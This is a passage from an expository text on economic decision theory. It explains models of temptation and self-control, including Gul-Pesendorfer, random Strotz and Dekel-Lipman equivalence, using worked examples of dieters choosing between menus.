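Averaging these numbers over two equally likely days gives the same menu values as before: 4 for broccoli alone, 2 with one snack added and 0 with both. If we pair w₁ with v₁ and w₂ with v₂, subtraction gives broccoli 4 and each snack 0 on both days, so under this pairing she always wants broccoli and eating a snack is a lapse.

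If we instead pair w₁ with v₂ and w₂ with v₁, her wants are completely different:

| Dish | Wants on day one (w₁ − v₂) | Wants on day two (w₂ − v₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 4 | 4 |
| Chocolate | 6 | −6 |
| Crisps | −6 | 6 |

On this account, she really wants chocolate on day one, though crisps tempt her, and the reverse is true on day two. When she eats chocolate on day one, she is resisting the crisps. She ranks {broccoli} first in the morning only because it is a safe choice when she doesn't know which day it will be.

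Both pairings give the same value to every menu, so we can't tell them apart from her choices between menus. Watching what she eats for lunch wouldn't help either, because that depends only on w₁ and w₂, which are the same in both.

Dekel and colleagues rule out the second account by assuming that her wants never vary, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Since her ranking satisfies their "desire for commitment" condition, an observer can conclude that uncertainty about her wants isn't the whole explanation, though her wants may still be uncertain.

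Even if we accept fixed wants, the pairing can change the choices we predict. Stovall (2014), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, gives an example with three outcomes, A, B and C. In the order A, B, C, their values are (2, 2, −4) under w₁, (1, 2, −3) under w₂, (−1, 2, −1) under v₁ and (−2, 2, 0) under v₂. The person's wants are then (6, 0, −6) under either pairing, but keeping them fixed requires w₁ to have probability ½ under one pairing and ⅔ under the other. Suppose she can have either A or a lottery that gives B with probability 0.9 and C otherwise. She prefers A under w₁ and the lottery under w₂, so she picks A half the time under the first pairing and two-thirds of the time under the second, even though her menu ranking is the same under both.

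This second problem often disappears when there are more outcomes. Dekel and colleagues note that, with fixed wants, the formula is identified if u, the temptations and a constant function are linearly independent. With two temptations, that requires at least four outcomes.

### Choosing between sets of menus

Stovall's solution is to study choices between *sets* of menus, such as food courts with several stalls. In his model, a person first chooses a food court, then learns what she wants that day and what will tempt her, and picks a stall. She is tempted only later, when she orders.

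Suppose a food court has one stall that sells only chocolate and another that sells only crisps. If the broccoli dieter always wants broccoli, both stalls are equally bad, and the food court is worth 0, no more than being committed to chocolate now. If she really wants chocolate on some days and crisps on others, she will go to the right stall each day, and neither stall will tempt her with the other snack. The food court is then worth 6, more than {broccoli} at 4. The observer can therefore tell the two cases apart just by asking whether she prefers the food court to a restaurant that serves only broccoli.

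Stovall assumes that extra stalls never make a food court worse, and that she never objects to dividing one stall's menu between two stalls. With these and some standard conditions, he proves that her ranking of food courts determines, up to changes of scale, what she wants on each kind of day and which temptations go with it. If her wants vary, the ranking doesn't determine the probabilities of the days, for the same reason as in the model of uncertain tastes. If her wants are fixed, it determines the probabilities too, and therefore whether she picks A half or two-thirds of the time. For this last result, one version of the model also requires that she isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The published version, *Temptation with uncertain normative preference* (2018), keeps the three-stage design.

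Stovall says that this achieves identification "using just ex ante preference", and the observer indeed never needs to see what she orders. But the observer does need her ranking of sets of menus, which contains more information than her ranking of menus.

The method also assumes a calm moment when the person already knows what she wants. In Stovall's example, a woman doesn't know whether steak or pasta is healthier for her, but she will learn the answer from a study tomorrow morning, before she enters a restaurant. The assumption is less plausible for someone who discovers what she wants by smelling the food, because she would already be tempted when choosing a stall.

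### Other reasons to want a shorter menu

We have assumed so far that the person avoids options because they tempt her. Dekel and colleagues concede that no menu ranking can prove this, since other motives may lead to the same behaviour.

One such motive is regret, which Sarver modelled in 2008. Suppose a diner has to order fish or curry before she finds out which the kitchen has cooked well. The good dish will be worth 4 to her and the other 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one, so either dish alone is worth 2. If both are on the menu, she will pick the wrong one half the time and lose 2 to regret, half of the 4 she missed. {Fish, curry} is therefore worth 2 − ½ × 2 = 1, so she prefers a menu with only one of the dishes.

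This violates set betweenness, so it rules out the Strotz model and the basic self-control model, but it fits the model with two temptations at once. If fish and curry each have a commitment utility of 2 and each tempts her with strength 1, then {fish, curry} is worth (2 + 1) − 1 − 1 = 1. When there are finitely many ways the dishes could turn out, the regret formula is a special case of the formula for several simultaneous temptations, with one "temptation" for each way. So a menu ranking can't show that a person feels regret but isn't tempted in this broad sense.

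Regret alone can't account for some rankings of menus. Lipman and Pesendorfer explain that, in Sarver's model, adding an option never improves a menu that already contains something a person would like at least as much if each were the only option. The dieter who was glad to see yoghurt added to broccoli and ice cream breaks this rule.

A person may also prefer a shorter menu because a long one takes more thought. In Ergin and Sarver's 2010 model, a person can put effort into learning more about her tastes before choosing. Extra options never hurt her, because she can ignore them and think no harder than before. To explain a preference for shorter menus, we would have to assume that she can't ignore them. Le Yaouanq, in work on naivety, examines when an observer can attribute pessimistic menu choices to the person's expectation that deciding will take effort.

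We can look for signs that a person finds deliberation effortful by changing when she has to decide. Suppose she likes two restaurants equally and a coin toss will determine which one she goes to. If deliberation takes effort, she will dislike having to choose a dish from each menu before the toss, because half her effort will be wasted. In the basic self-control model, she doesn't care whether she chooses before or after the toss. Noor and Takeoka drop that model's independence axiom so that she can prefer to order before the toss, because a half chance of dessert is easier to refuse than a dessert in front of her.

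Shame is harder to tell from temptation. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes in which people could either divide $10 with a stranger or take $9 and leave without the stranger ever hearing about the offer. Eleven of the 40 people took the $9, including two who had intended to give the stranger nothing. Dillenberger and Sadowski explain this with a model much like the self-control model, in which the "temptation" is to be generous and refusing causes shame. This is the same pattern of menu choice as that of a dieter who avoids burgers she would have resisted anyway. To tell shame from an ordinary urge to give, we would have to vary whether the stranger finds out.

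Guilt can produce a more distinctive pattern of menu choices. Suppose a dieter will eat frozen yoghurt whenever it is available. Dekel and colleagues suggest that she might prefer {yoghurt, ice cream} to {yoghurt}, because she can feel virtuous about refusing the ice cream, and prefer {yoghurt} to {broccoli, yoghurt}, because she would feel guilty about refusing the broccoli. The first preference violates desire for commitment, so it can't come from temptation as they define it. The second violates Kreps's condition that larger menus are never worse, so uncertain tastes can't explain it either. Noor and Ren (2022) add that avoiding guilt may itself make people feel guilty, as when someone crosses the street to avoid a charity collector. Their model treats the wish to avoid guilt as a temptation.

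Finally, the person may not expect to make the choice herself. Suppose the salad eater sends a colleague out for lunch, has no idea how he will choose, and values a menu by putting weight ¾ on its best item and ¼ on its worst. {Salad, burger} is then worth ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0 = 3, as in the self-control model. The two models also agree on every menu of salad-and-burger lotteries. Lipman and Pesendorfer point out that this way of valuing menus, which Olszewski proposed for people facing unknown odds, is always a special case of the self-control formula in which v ranks options in the reverse order of u. A third dish could distinguish the two models, because if the colleague is choosing, the dish that seems to tempt her most must always be the one she ranks last.

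## Why do resisting temptation at a cost and sometimes giving in predict the same choices between menus?

In the self-control model, the salad eater always orders the salad. She values {salad, burger} at 3, because the salad is worth 4 to her and resisting the burger takes away 1. Someone who never resists, but craves the burger on only a quarter of her visits, also values the menu at 3, since ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0 = 3. We could match any value between 0 and 4 for a single menu by choosing the probability of a craving, so this one match shows little. But Dekel and Lipman proved that one fixed distribution of cravings gives the same value as the self-control model for *every* menu of lotteries.

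### Two models of uncertain temptation

Both of the models they compare keep the commitment utility u fixed and leave only the temptation to chance. (From here on M stands for a menu, because Dekel and Lipman use A for something else.)

In the *random Strotz model*, chance picks a utility function w for the later self, who takes the option with the highest w and settles ties in favour of u. In the morning the person knows how likely each w is but not which one she will get. She values a menu by the average commitment utility of what she will end up eating:

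V(M) = the average, over w, of the highest u(p) among the options p in M that maximise w.

The broccoli dieter who gives in to a craving for either chocolate or crisps is an example.

In the *random self-control model*, chance picks a temptation utility v. Whatever it turns out to be, she compromises between u and v and loses utility by resisting:

V(M) = the average, over v, of max [u(p) + v(p)] − max v(q), taking both maxima over the options in M.

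If only one temptation is possible, these are the ordinary Strotz and self-control models.

### The proof

By Dekel and Lipman's Theorem 1, any menu preference that fits the random self-control model also fits a random Strotz model. Given a self-control model with a single temptation v, we can construct a model of a person who always gives in but ranks menus the same way.

1. Let her later self maximise v + Au, where A is a number between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely. A is the weight that her later self still gives to what she wanted in the morning. If A is 0, she cares only about the temptation. If A is 1, she maximises u + v, as the person in the self-control model always does.

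2. Fix a menu. An option p scores v(p) + Au(p). If we plot this score against A, we get a straight line that starts at height v(p) and has slope u(p). At each A, she picks the option whose line is highest. Let U(A) be the height of that line.

3. While she keeps picking the same option, U rises at a rate equal to that option's u. The slope of U at any A is therefore the commitment utility of what she eats at that A. Economists call this the *envelope* argument, because U is the upper edge of a bundle of lines. U has a kink wherever the highest line changes, but there are at most countably many kinks, even on a menu with infinitely many lotteries. The chance that A lands exactly on one is zero, so ties don't affect the average.

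4. The value of the menu to her is the average of u(what she eats at A) as A runs from 0 to 1. That is the average slope of U over an interval of length 1, which is just the total rise of U:

V(M) = ∫₀¹ u(what she eats at A) dA = U(1) − U(0).

5. At A = 1 the highest score is max (u + v), and at A = 0 it is max v. So V(M) = max (u + v) − max v, which is the self-control formula.

If v is uncertain, we do the same for each possible v and average the results. This amounts to randomly drawing first the temptation and then the weight A.

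Dekel and Lipman (2009) explain in their slides, *Costly Self Control vs. Overwhelming Temptation*, that they took the argument from auction theory. We can think of A as how much a bidder values an object, u as his probability of getting it, and v as the money he receives or pays. According to a standard result, the change in a bidder's expected gain as his valuation rises depends only on his probabilities of winning.

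### The salad eater's numbers

The salad has u = 4 and v = 0, so it scores 4A. The burger has u = 0 and v = 1, so it always scores 1. The later self eats the burger when A is below ¼ and the salad otherwise, so it chooses the salad 75% of the time. U stays at 1 until A reaches ¼, then climbs to 4, a total rise of 3, which is the same as 4 − 1 in the self-control model.

Dekel and Lipman's slides explain the equality simply for a menu like this one. One person's loss from resisting equals the other's chance of giving in multiplied by her loss when she does. Here, that is 1 = ¼ × 4.

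Longer menus are a better test, because the two people may react quite differently to a new option. Suppose the restaurant adds a cheese sandwich with u = 2 and v = 0.8. The person in the self-control model ignores it, because the salad still has the highest u + v and the burger is still the most tempting, so the menu is still worth 3 to her. The person who gives in eats the sandwich instead of a burger when A is between 0.1 and 0.25, which gains her 2, and instead of a salad when A is between 0.25 and 0.4, which loses her 2. The two ranges have the same length, so the gains and losses cancel and the menu is worth 3 to her as well, although she now eats 60% salads, 30% sandwiches and 10% burgers.

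The cancellation happens with any numbers that give the salad the highest u + v and the burger the highest v. The menu's value depends only on the two ends of U, so an option that is best only somewhere in between can change what she eats but not the menu's value to her.

In the random Strotz model, a later self who maximises v + Au gives some weight to u, but she isn't exercising self-control, because that weight is part of what she wants at the time. She eats what she most wants at lunch and suffers nothing for passing up the rest, whereas someone in the self-control model who eats the salad suffers for having resisted the burger. The two also behave differently, since the self-control person maximises v + u every day, while the random Strotz person does so only when her later self is the most virtuous possible, with A = 1.

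### Earlier versions with two selves

Economists had already noticed that the self-control formula could describe someone who sometimes loses control. Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, model the person at lunchtime as a planner, who wants to maximise u + v, and a doer, who wants to maximise v. Each spends effort, and their chance of getting their way equals their share of the total effort.

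For the salad eater, the planner prefers the salad by 4 − 1 = 3 and the doer prefers the burger by 1. In equilibrium, they exert effort in proportion to these stakes, 9/16 for the planner and 3/16 for the doer. The planner therefore wins three-quarters of the time, and the menu is worth 3.

This works only if the morning self doesn't count the effort. Bénabou and Pycia leave it out on the ground that she cares only about what she will eat. If she also subtracted the two sides' combined effort of ¾, the menu would be worth 2.25. Bénabou and Pycia also let a cue, such as the smell of frying, make the doer's effort more effective. If that effort becomes three times as effective, the odds of giving in triple from 1:3 to 1:1, and the value of the menu falls to 2.

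This contest is only between the option with the highest u + v and the one with the highest v, so when the sandwich joins the menu, Bénabou and Pycia's diner still eats salad 75% of the time and a burger 25% of the time, and never the sandwich. The three people therefore rank every menu the same way, but each eats a different mix of lunches.

In *A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation*, Chatterjee and Krishna (2009) suppose that an "alter ego" makes the later choice with some probability. Dekel and Lipman explain that the 2007 version could reproduce every ranking of menus that the self-control model allows, but only by letting this probability vary from menu to menu in ways that are hard to interpret. The published version keeps the probability the same for all menus and no longer covers the self-control model.

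We can see why by replacing the burger with something less tempting, a lottery that gives a burger with probability ¾ and plain rice otherwise. With the earlier numbers for rice (u = 0 and v = −1), this lottery has u = 0 and v = 0.5. In the self-control model, a menu of salad and this lottery is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. An alter ego who appears a quarter of the time would still take the lottery, so the menu would be worth only 3. It would be worth 3.5 if she appeared an eighth of the time.

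In Dekel and Lipman's version, the distribution of A doesn't have to change. The later self now gives in only when A is below ⅛, so it gives in less often when the temptation is weaker.

### Which patterns of giving in look like self-control?

Theorem 1 uses one specific pattern of giving in, where every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Few people who give in would follow that pattern. But Dekel and Lipman's Theorem 2 shows that a very wide range of other patterns also predict the same choices between menus as a self-control model, if that model allows uncertain temptations.

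The first step is to let A be uniform between any two numbers a and b. We can write A = a + (b − a)B, where B is uniform between 0 and 1. The later self then maximises v + au + (b − a)Bu. Dividing this by b − a changes none of her choices, so she might as well maximise

(v + au)/(b − a) + Bu.

This is the later self from Theorem 1, with (v + au)/(b − a) in place of v. She therefore ranks menus like someone in the self-control model whose temptation utility is (v + au)/(b − a).

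The next step deals with weights that are not equally likely. A *density* is a curve whose area over any range gives the probability that A falls in that range. Suppose the density has height 1.5 for A between 0 and ½, and height 0.5 for A between ½ and 1, so that strong temptations are more common than weak ones. We can cut the area under it horizontally at height 0.5:

- The lower slice runs from 0 to 1 and has area 0.5. Within it A is uniform between 0 and 1, which corresponds to the temptation utility v.
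- The upper slice runs from 0 to ½ and also has area 0.5. Within it A is uniform between 0 and ½, which corresponds to the temptation utility 2v.

This person therefore ranks menus like someone who resists a temptation of v on half of all days and 2v on the other half. For example, given {salad, burger}, she gives in when A is below ¼, which has probability 1.5 × ¼ = 37.5%, so the menu is worth 62.5% of 4, or 2.5. Someone who resists always eats the salad and values the menu at 3 on days with temptation v and at 2 on days with temptation 2v, which also averages 2.5.

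If the density is a smooth curve, we slice it at every height. Each slice covers the values of A where the curve is above that height. If the curve has two humps, some slices are in two pieces, which we treat separately. The areas of all the slices add up to 1, the area under the curve, so we can use them as probabilities.

This works as long as every slice consists of intervals. Dekel and Lipman therefore require the density to be *lower semicontinuous*, meaning that for any height, the values of A where the density exceeds that height form an open set. Continuous densities satisfy this, and so do densities with jumps if we use the lower value at each jump. The density can differ between kinds of temptation. For example, cravings for burgers may tend to be stronger than cravings for cake. By Theorem 2, a menu preference fits the random self-control model exactly when it fits a random Strotz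 model with densities of this kind.

### Where the equivalence stops

This argument does not cover the ordinary Strotz model, which has no randomness. In that model A is always 0, so all the probability is on one point, and the slicing would mean dividing by an interval length of zero.

We can still get as close as we like. If A is uniform between 0 and 0.001, the corresponding temptation utility is 1,000v. In the previous section, we applied this multiplier to a menu of salad and a burger-or-rice lottery with v = 0.002 and u = 0, and found that the menu was worth 2. In the random Strotz version, the menu has this value because the later self gives in when 4A is below 0.002, or equivalently when A is below 0.0005, which happens half the time.

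Dekel and Lipman (2007), in *Preferences with Uncertain Temptations*, an earlier set of slides, note that putting positive probability on a single temptation makes menu values jump. (The exceptions are a later self who agrees with u completely and one who wants the exact reverse.) Suppose A is exactly 0 on 1% of days. When the burger-or-rice lottery goes from exactly as tempting as the salad to very slightly more tempting, the later self switches to it on all of those days, and the menu's value drops by 0.04. The random self-control model never produces such a drop.

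No experiment could detect such a jump for certain. As we saw, a large enough multiplier on the temptation makes the self-control formula match the Strotz values on any finite list of finite menus. The same is true of each possible temptation, so for any such list, some random self-control model will fit exactly.

In both sets of slides, Dekel and Lipman conjectured that jumps were the only thing the random Strotz model could produce that the random self-control model couldn't. Their published theorems imply that this isn't quite right. Probability can be spread over separate points, none of which has positive probability, so that no interval can be cut from the distribution. The menu values then have no jumps, but the random self-control model still can't produce them. This exception would hardly matter for real diners.

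A more practical limit is that the theorem covers only people who face one temptation at a time. The previous section described a dieter who resists two snacks at once and values {chocolate, crisps} at −2, although either snack alone is worth 0. Someone who simply gives in couldn't have this ranking, because she eats something from the menu and so can't do worse on average than its worst item.

Within these limits, conditions on menu rankings can't support one explanation over the other. In 2010, Stovall found conditions that characterise the random self-control model when there are finitely many possible temptations. The main one is a weaker form of set betweenness, which applies only when every item on one menu is at least as good as every item on the other. Dekel and Lipman point out that, by their theorem, Stovall's conditions also characterise a class of random Strotz models.

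### Many accounts of resisting

The slicing can also turn one self-control account into another. The salad eater who always resists has the same ranking as someone whose later self has A uniform between 0 and 1. We can cut that range at 0.2.

The piece from 0 to 0.2 has probability 0.2 and corresponds to the temptation utility 5v. On such days the burger tempts her with strength 5. Its total is 0 + 5 = 5 and the salad's is 4 + 0 = 4, so she eats the burger, and the menu is worth 5 − 5 = 0.

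The piece from 0.2 to 1 has probability 0.8 and corresponds to (v + 0.2u)/0.8, which is 1.25 for the burger and 1 for the salad. She eats the salad, which scores 4 + 1 = 5, so the menu is worth 5 − 1.25 = 3.75.

The menu is still worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 on average, and the average value of every other menu is also unchanged. But she now eats the salad only 80% of the time.

| Account of the salad eater | Salads eaten | Average loss from eating burgers | Average loss from resisting | Value of {salad, burger} |
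|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always resists | 100% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resists on most days | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Never resists | 75% | 1 | 0 | 3 |

From her menu ranking, we can infer that the burger's presence lowers the menu's value to her by 1 in total, but not how much of this loss comes from eating burgers and how much from the effort of not eating them. Dekel and Lipman also prove that observing her lunches as well would separate the person who never resists from the other two.

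We could have cut the range anywhere. A cut at any point c below ¼ produces a person who eats the burger with probability c, so an observer who knew all her menu rankings and was certain that she compromises could still forecast anything between 75% and 100% salads. We can also cut the range into many pieces. With 100 equal pieces, the temptation utility for the lowest is 100v, and her choices of what to eat are almost the same as those of the person who never resists. Dekel and Lipman note that cutting the range into smaller and smaller pieces never converges to a final self-control model, because the temptations grow without limit.

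### Only one account of giving in

The random Strotz model doesn't have this problem. Dekel and Lipman's Theorem 3 states that two random Strotz models with the same menu ranking have the same u, up to a change of scale, and give the same probability to every set of later rankings. (A later self with utility w makes the same choices as one with utility 2w, so only the rankings matter.) An observer who is sure that a person always gives in can therefore work out from her menu ranking how often she expects to eat each dish.

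The reason is easiest to see when only A is uncertain. Consider two lotteries over salad, burger and rice:

- The better one gives salad with probability ¼, burger with probability ¼ and rice with probability ½. It has u = 1 and v = −0.25.
- The worse one gives burger with probability ⅝ and rice with probability ⅜. It has u = 0 and v = 0.25.

The later self picks the better lottery when −0.25 + A is at least 0.25, which means A is at least ½. The value of the menu containing both lotteries is therefore the probability that A is at least ½. We can find that value by asking which one-item menu she likes as much as this one. Other pairs of lotteries have other thresholds, so we can trace the whole distribution of A by using enough pairs.

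When there are several kinds of temptation, Dekel and Lipman use longer menus with a pair of nearly identical lotteries for each kind. They arrange the pairs so that each temptation draws the later self towards the matching pair. As the lotteries in each pair get closer together, the menu's value comes to depend only on how likely the later self is to pick the better lottery in a pair.

This uniqueness holds only within the family of models. Suppose two observers see the same complete ranking of menus. One assumes that the salad eater always gives in to temptation, and forecasts that she will choose salad 75% of the time. The other assumes that she resists a single known temptation, and forecasts 100%, which is also a unique answer by Gul and Pesendorfer's result. At least one of them is wrong. A unique answer is therefore no reason to believe in a family of models, though it is convenient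 for someone who already has good reason to.

In their 2009 slides, Dekel and Lipman suggest that economists had been "too quick" to drop Strotz's older approach for Gul and Pesendorfer's. They list among the unappealing features of Strotz's approach that menu values jump and that nobody ever compromises. Uncertainty about the temptation can remove the jumps, and menu rankings can't show whether anybody compromises. This seems a fair answer to those two complaints, though it isn't evidence that people actually give in.

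An observer who correctly assumed the random Strotz model would still learn only which choices the person expects, not what causes them. The salad eater from the previous section, who sends a colleague for lunch, puts weight ¾ on the best item of a menu and ¼ on the worst. Lipman and Pesendorfer observe that this is also a random Strotz model, in which the later self agrees with u with probability ¾ and wants the exact reverse with probability ¼. In this example the "later self" is the colleague, and nobody is tempted.

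### Who fears temptation more?

Since the distribution of temptations is unique within the random Strotz model, we can use it to compare people. Dekel and Lipman call Ann *more temptation averse* than Bob if they both rank one-item menus the same way and Ann would rather commit to an item than keep the menu containing it whenever Bob would.

Suppose the salad eater has a sister with the same u and v, but with A uniform between 0 and ½. The sister gives in to the burger half the time, so {salad, burger} is worth 2 to her. Adding a lottery that gives salad with probability 0.6 and burger otherwise changes neither woman's value for the menu, because the later self never strictly prefers the lottery to both dishes. The lottery alone is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The sister would therefore rather commit to the lottery, while the salad eater, who values the menu at 3, would rather keep the menu.

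By Theorem 4, one person is more temptation averse than another exactly when both face the same kinds of temptation with the same probabilities and, for each kind, the first is at least as likely as the second to have an A below any given number.

The 2009 slides represent the possible later selves as points on a globe. The North Pole is the self who agrees with u, and the South Pole is the self who wants the exact reverse. Each point on the equator is a different kind of temptation. A point on the equator is drawn at random, followed by a random distance north or south from it. Two people are comparable if their points on the equator have the same probability distribution, and the more temptation-averse person's later self tends to be further south. If one person is tempted to overeat and the other to oversleep, the theorem doesn't rank them.

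The sister's ranking does not show whether she eats more burgers, because it fits two models. In the random Strotz model she does eat more, with 50% against 25%. In a self-control model with temptation utility 2v, she orders the salad every time, as the salad eater does, but finds it twice as hard.

### When a more tempting menu weakens resistance

In the models so far, resisting a temptation of a given strength always costs the same. Noor and Takeoka let the cost rise with the strongest temptation on the menu. Their formula is

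V(M) = max [u(p) − ψ × (max v(q) − v(p))],

where ψ is a number that increases with max v(q), the strength of the most tempting option.

Lipman and Pesendorfer give an example with a healthy dish, a small dessert and a large dessert. The commitment utilities are 10, 5 and −4, the temptation utilities are 0, 2 and 4, and ψ equals max v. If the menu contains only the healthy dish and the small dessert, ψ is 2. The person orders the healthy dish, because 10 − 2 × 2 = 6 is more than the 5 from the small dessert. If the large dessert is also on the menu, ψ rises to 4. The healthy dish then yields 10 − 4 × 4 = −6, the small dessert 5 − 4 × 2 = −3 and the large dessert −4, so she orders the small dessert. No single ranking of the three dishes could produce both choices.

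Lipman and Pesendorfer point out that the argument behind Theorem 1 still works if the distribution of A depends on the menu. The later self maximises v + Au, with A uniform between 0 and 1/ψ, so a more tempting menu pushes A towards 0. With the numbers in their example, this gives:

| Menu | Value in both models | Orders when resisting is costly | Orders when she gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy dish, small dessert | 6 | Healthy dish | Small dessert 80%, healthy dish 20% |
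| Healthy dish, small dessert, large dessert | −3 | Small dessert | Large dessert 89%, small dessert 11% |

The two accounts now differ on what she usually eats from either menu, though they match exactly on what each menu is worth to her.

This result is somewhat less impressive than Theorem 1, which uses one fixed distribution for every menu, because the distribution now depends on the menu. But the dependence is much easier to interpret than in Chatterjee and Krishna's early version, because the distribution depends only on the most tempting item on the menu, and making that item more tempting always makes giving in more likely.

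Past behaviour can shift the distribution in the same way. In Gul and Pesendorfer's 2007 model of addiction, yesterday's consumption multiplies today's temptation. Lipman and Pesendorfer show that this model predicts the same choices between menus as one in which a person gives in more often after a lapse. Suppose that eating a burger doubles the strength of the next day's temptation. If the salad eater gives in whenever A is too low, her chance of eating a burger rises from 25% to 50% the day after she has had one. If she instead resists at a cost, she still orders the salad that day, but the cost rises from 1 to 2.

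## Can choices made from the menu settle which mechanism is at work?

The salad eater's ranking of menus fits one account in which she orders salad every day and another in which she orders a burger a quarter of the time. Observing what she orders helps us tell which account is true, but only if we combine her orders with her ranking of menus, and only if she correctly predicts what she will order.

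### Lunches without the morning ranking

Dekel and Lipman conclude that choices from menus can't in general distinguish the random self-control model from the random Strotz model, even if an observer sees what a person picks from every possible menu, unless the observer also knows how she ranks the menus. In both models, she picks the option that scores highest on a randomly drawn expected utility function, which is u + v in the self-control model and w in the Strotz model. The Strotz model's rule for ties sometimes makes it possible to tell them apart. For example, a woman who orders salad every day may be resisting the burger, or she may just feel like salad at lunchtime.

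Her lunches don't even show what she wants in the morning. In the self-control model, they depend only on the total u + v, which is 4 for the salad and 1 for the burger. We get the same totals if the salad has u = 0 and v = 4 while the burger has u = 10 and v = −9. With these values, she wants the burger in the morning but gives in to the temptation of salad at lunch every day. Dekel and Lipman point out that any commitment utility will fit her lunches if we choose the temptations to match.

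Lunches can still tell us a lot about the utilities she maximises when she orders. Gul and Pesendorfer, in *Random expected utility* (2006), proved that a person's choices fit a random expected utility model exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Adding options to a menu never makes her more likely to pick one that was already there.
- She never picks a lottery that is just a mixture of other options on the menu, such as a coin toss between the salad and the burger.
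- If we mix every option on a menu with the same lottery in the same proportion, she picks each one as often as before.
- Her choice frequencies don't jump as we gradually change the proportions in which menus are mixed.

Her choices then also determine how likely she is to have each ranking of lotteries. If the menus contained only plain dishes, her choices might not determine how likely each ranking is. For example, she might rank four dishes in the order soup, salad, cake, pudding on half of all days, and salad, soup, pudding, cake on the other half. Another woman's two equally likely rankings might be soup, salad, pudding, cake and salad, soup, cake, pudding. The two women would choose with the same frequencies from every menu of plain dishes, because whenever soup or salad is available, neither woman's choice shows which dessert she prefers that day.

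Each woman now chooses among four lotteries, each of which pairs one savoury dish with one dessert and gives her either with equal probability. Someone who maximises expected utility picks the lottery that pairs her favourite savoury dish with her favourite dessert. The first woman therefore picks soup-and-cake or salad-and-pudding, while the second picks soup-and-pudding or salad-and-cake.

This relies on expected utility, as *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) shows with two examples. In the first, two equally likely tastes agree on a line across the triangle of lotteries, with everything above it better than everything below it, but they rank the lotteries within each side differently. Swapping the lower halves of the two tastes gives two new tastes that produce the same choice frequencies. A person picks from above the line whenever she can, so no single choice shows which upper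 half belongs with which lower half. Mixing lotteries no longer helps, because each mixture also lies on one side of the line or the other. These tastes aren't especially strange, since they all agree on the best and worst prizes and favour a better chance of a better prize.

In Lin's other example, nobody in a population follows expected utility, yet their combined choices meet all of Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions. Meeting them therefore doesn't show that any individual maximises expected utility. Lin finds that uniqueness can return if we restrict the permitted tastes further, or if we can see what the same person would pick from several menus while in the same mood.

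Even when choices from menus determine every parameter in a model, they may not show what those parameters represent. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) models a person who, with probability α, deliberates and picks the option she ranks highest. Otherwise she chooses intuitively, picking each option with probability proportional to a weight that reflects its attractiveness. The paper proves that her choices from menus of two and three options are enough to recover α, her ranking and the weights.

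Suppose she ranks salad first, then burger, then rice. When all three are available, she orders a burger or rice only on intuitive days, so if she orders burgers three times as often as rice, their weights are in the ratio 3:1. If she also picks the burger from {burger, rice} 90% of the time, then 0.9 = α + (1 − α) × ¾, so α is 0.6. But Masatlioglu and Vu note that the same formula describes someone who only sometimes remembers which dish is best, or who follows a recommended ranking with probability α, so we can't tell from an α of 0.6 whether she deliberated.

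### Comparing a menu with what she eats from it

We can do better by combining her lunches with her ranking of menus. In the random Strotz model, a menu is worth exactly the average commitment utility of what she eats from it. In the random self-control model, it is worth that average minus her average loss from resisting. We can therefore calculate

gap = u(average choice from the menu) − value of the menu.

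The average choice is the lottery that gives each dish as often as she orders it. If she always resists the burger, her average choice from {salad, burger} is worth 4 and the menu is worth 3, so the gap between them is 1. If she resists on most days and orders salad 80% of the time, the gap is 3.2 − 3 = 0.2. If she never resists and orders salad 75% of the time, the gap is 3 − 3 = 0.

This comparison is the idea behind Dekel and Lipman's Theorem 5. Suppose one person fits the random Strotz model and another fits the random self-control model. If they rank one-item menus the same way and make the same choices from every menu, then by the theorem the self-control person is more temptation averse, and strictly so if anything tempts her. She chooses the same things as the other person but also loses something by resisting, so she will give up more to avoid temptation.

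An observer could run the test without measuring any utilities. The observer would first record how often a diner orders the salad from {salad, burger}, then ask her in the morning to compare that menu with a lottery that gives her salad with the same frequency and a burger otherwise, with no later choice. If she simply gives in to temptation sometimes, she will be indifferent. If resisting is unpleasant, she will prefer the lottery, because it gives her the same chance of each lunch without the effort of resisting.

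A gap of zero on one menu is weak evidence. If the burger tempts her with strength 6, she eats it, and the gap is zero because she hasn't resisted anything. She might still resist milder temptations with effort, so the observer should try temptations of several strengths.

The theorem's claim of a strict difference needs an exception for one extreme case, in which no menu reveals a gap. Suppose the temptation is always the exact reverse of what she wants and always outweighs it. She then picks the worst item on every menu and never resists, so the self-control and Strotz formulas give the same values and the same choices.

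A more serious difficulty is that the gap can be tiny. For the self-control person we obtained by cutting the range of A into 100 equal pieces, it is at most 4/100 = 0.04 on any menu of salad, burger and rice lotteries, because commitment utilities differ by at most 4 and each piece covers a hundredth of the range. No realistic experiment would distinguish her from someone who never resists. A clearly positive gap is therefore evidence against the random Strotz model, but a gap near zero shows only that the person loses little utility by resisting on the menus we tried.

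### Do the tastes she foresees match the ones she has?

For people with uncertain tastes and no temptation, Ahn and Sarver worked out how the two kinds of data should fit together. They assume that a person's menu ranking fits the model of uncertain tastes from earlier, with finitely many tastes, and that her choices from menus fit random expected utility. They then add two conditions:

1. If adding an option improves a menu, she sometimes chooses that option from the larger menu.
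2. If she sometimes chooses an added option, and not just because of a tie, then adding it improves the menu.

A diner who sees two identical steaks on a menu may toss a coin and order the second, although she would lose nothing if the restaurant removed it. To exclude such ties, Ahn and Sarver apply the second condition only to options she would still sometimes choose after any small enough change to the option and the rest of the menu. The second steak doesn't qualify, because she would never order it if it were slightly worse than the first.

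Ahn and Sarver prove that these two conditions hold exactly when one list of tastes, with one set of probabilities and utilities, explains both what she chooses in the morning and what she orders at lunch. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique up to a common change of scale.

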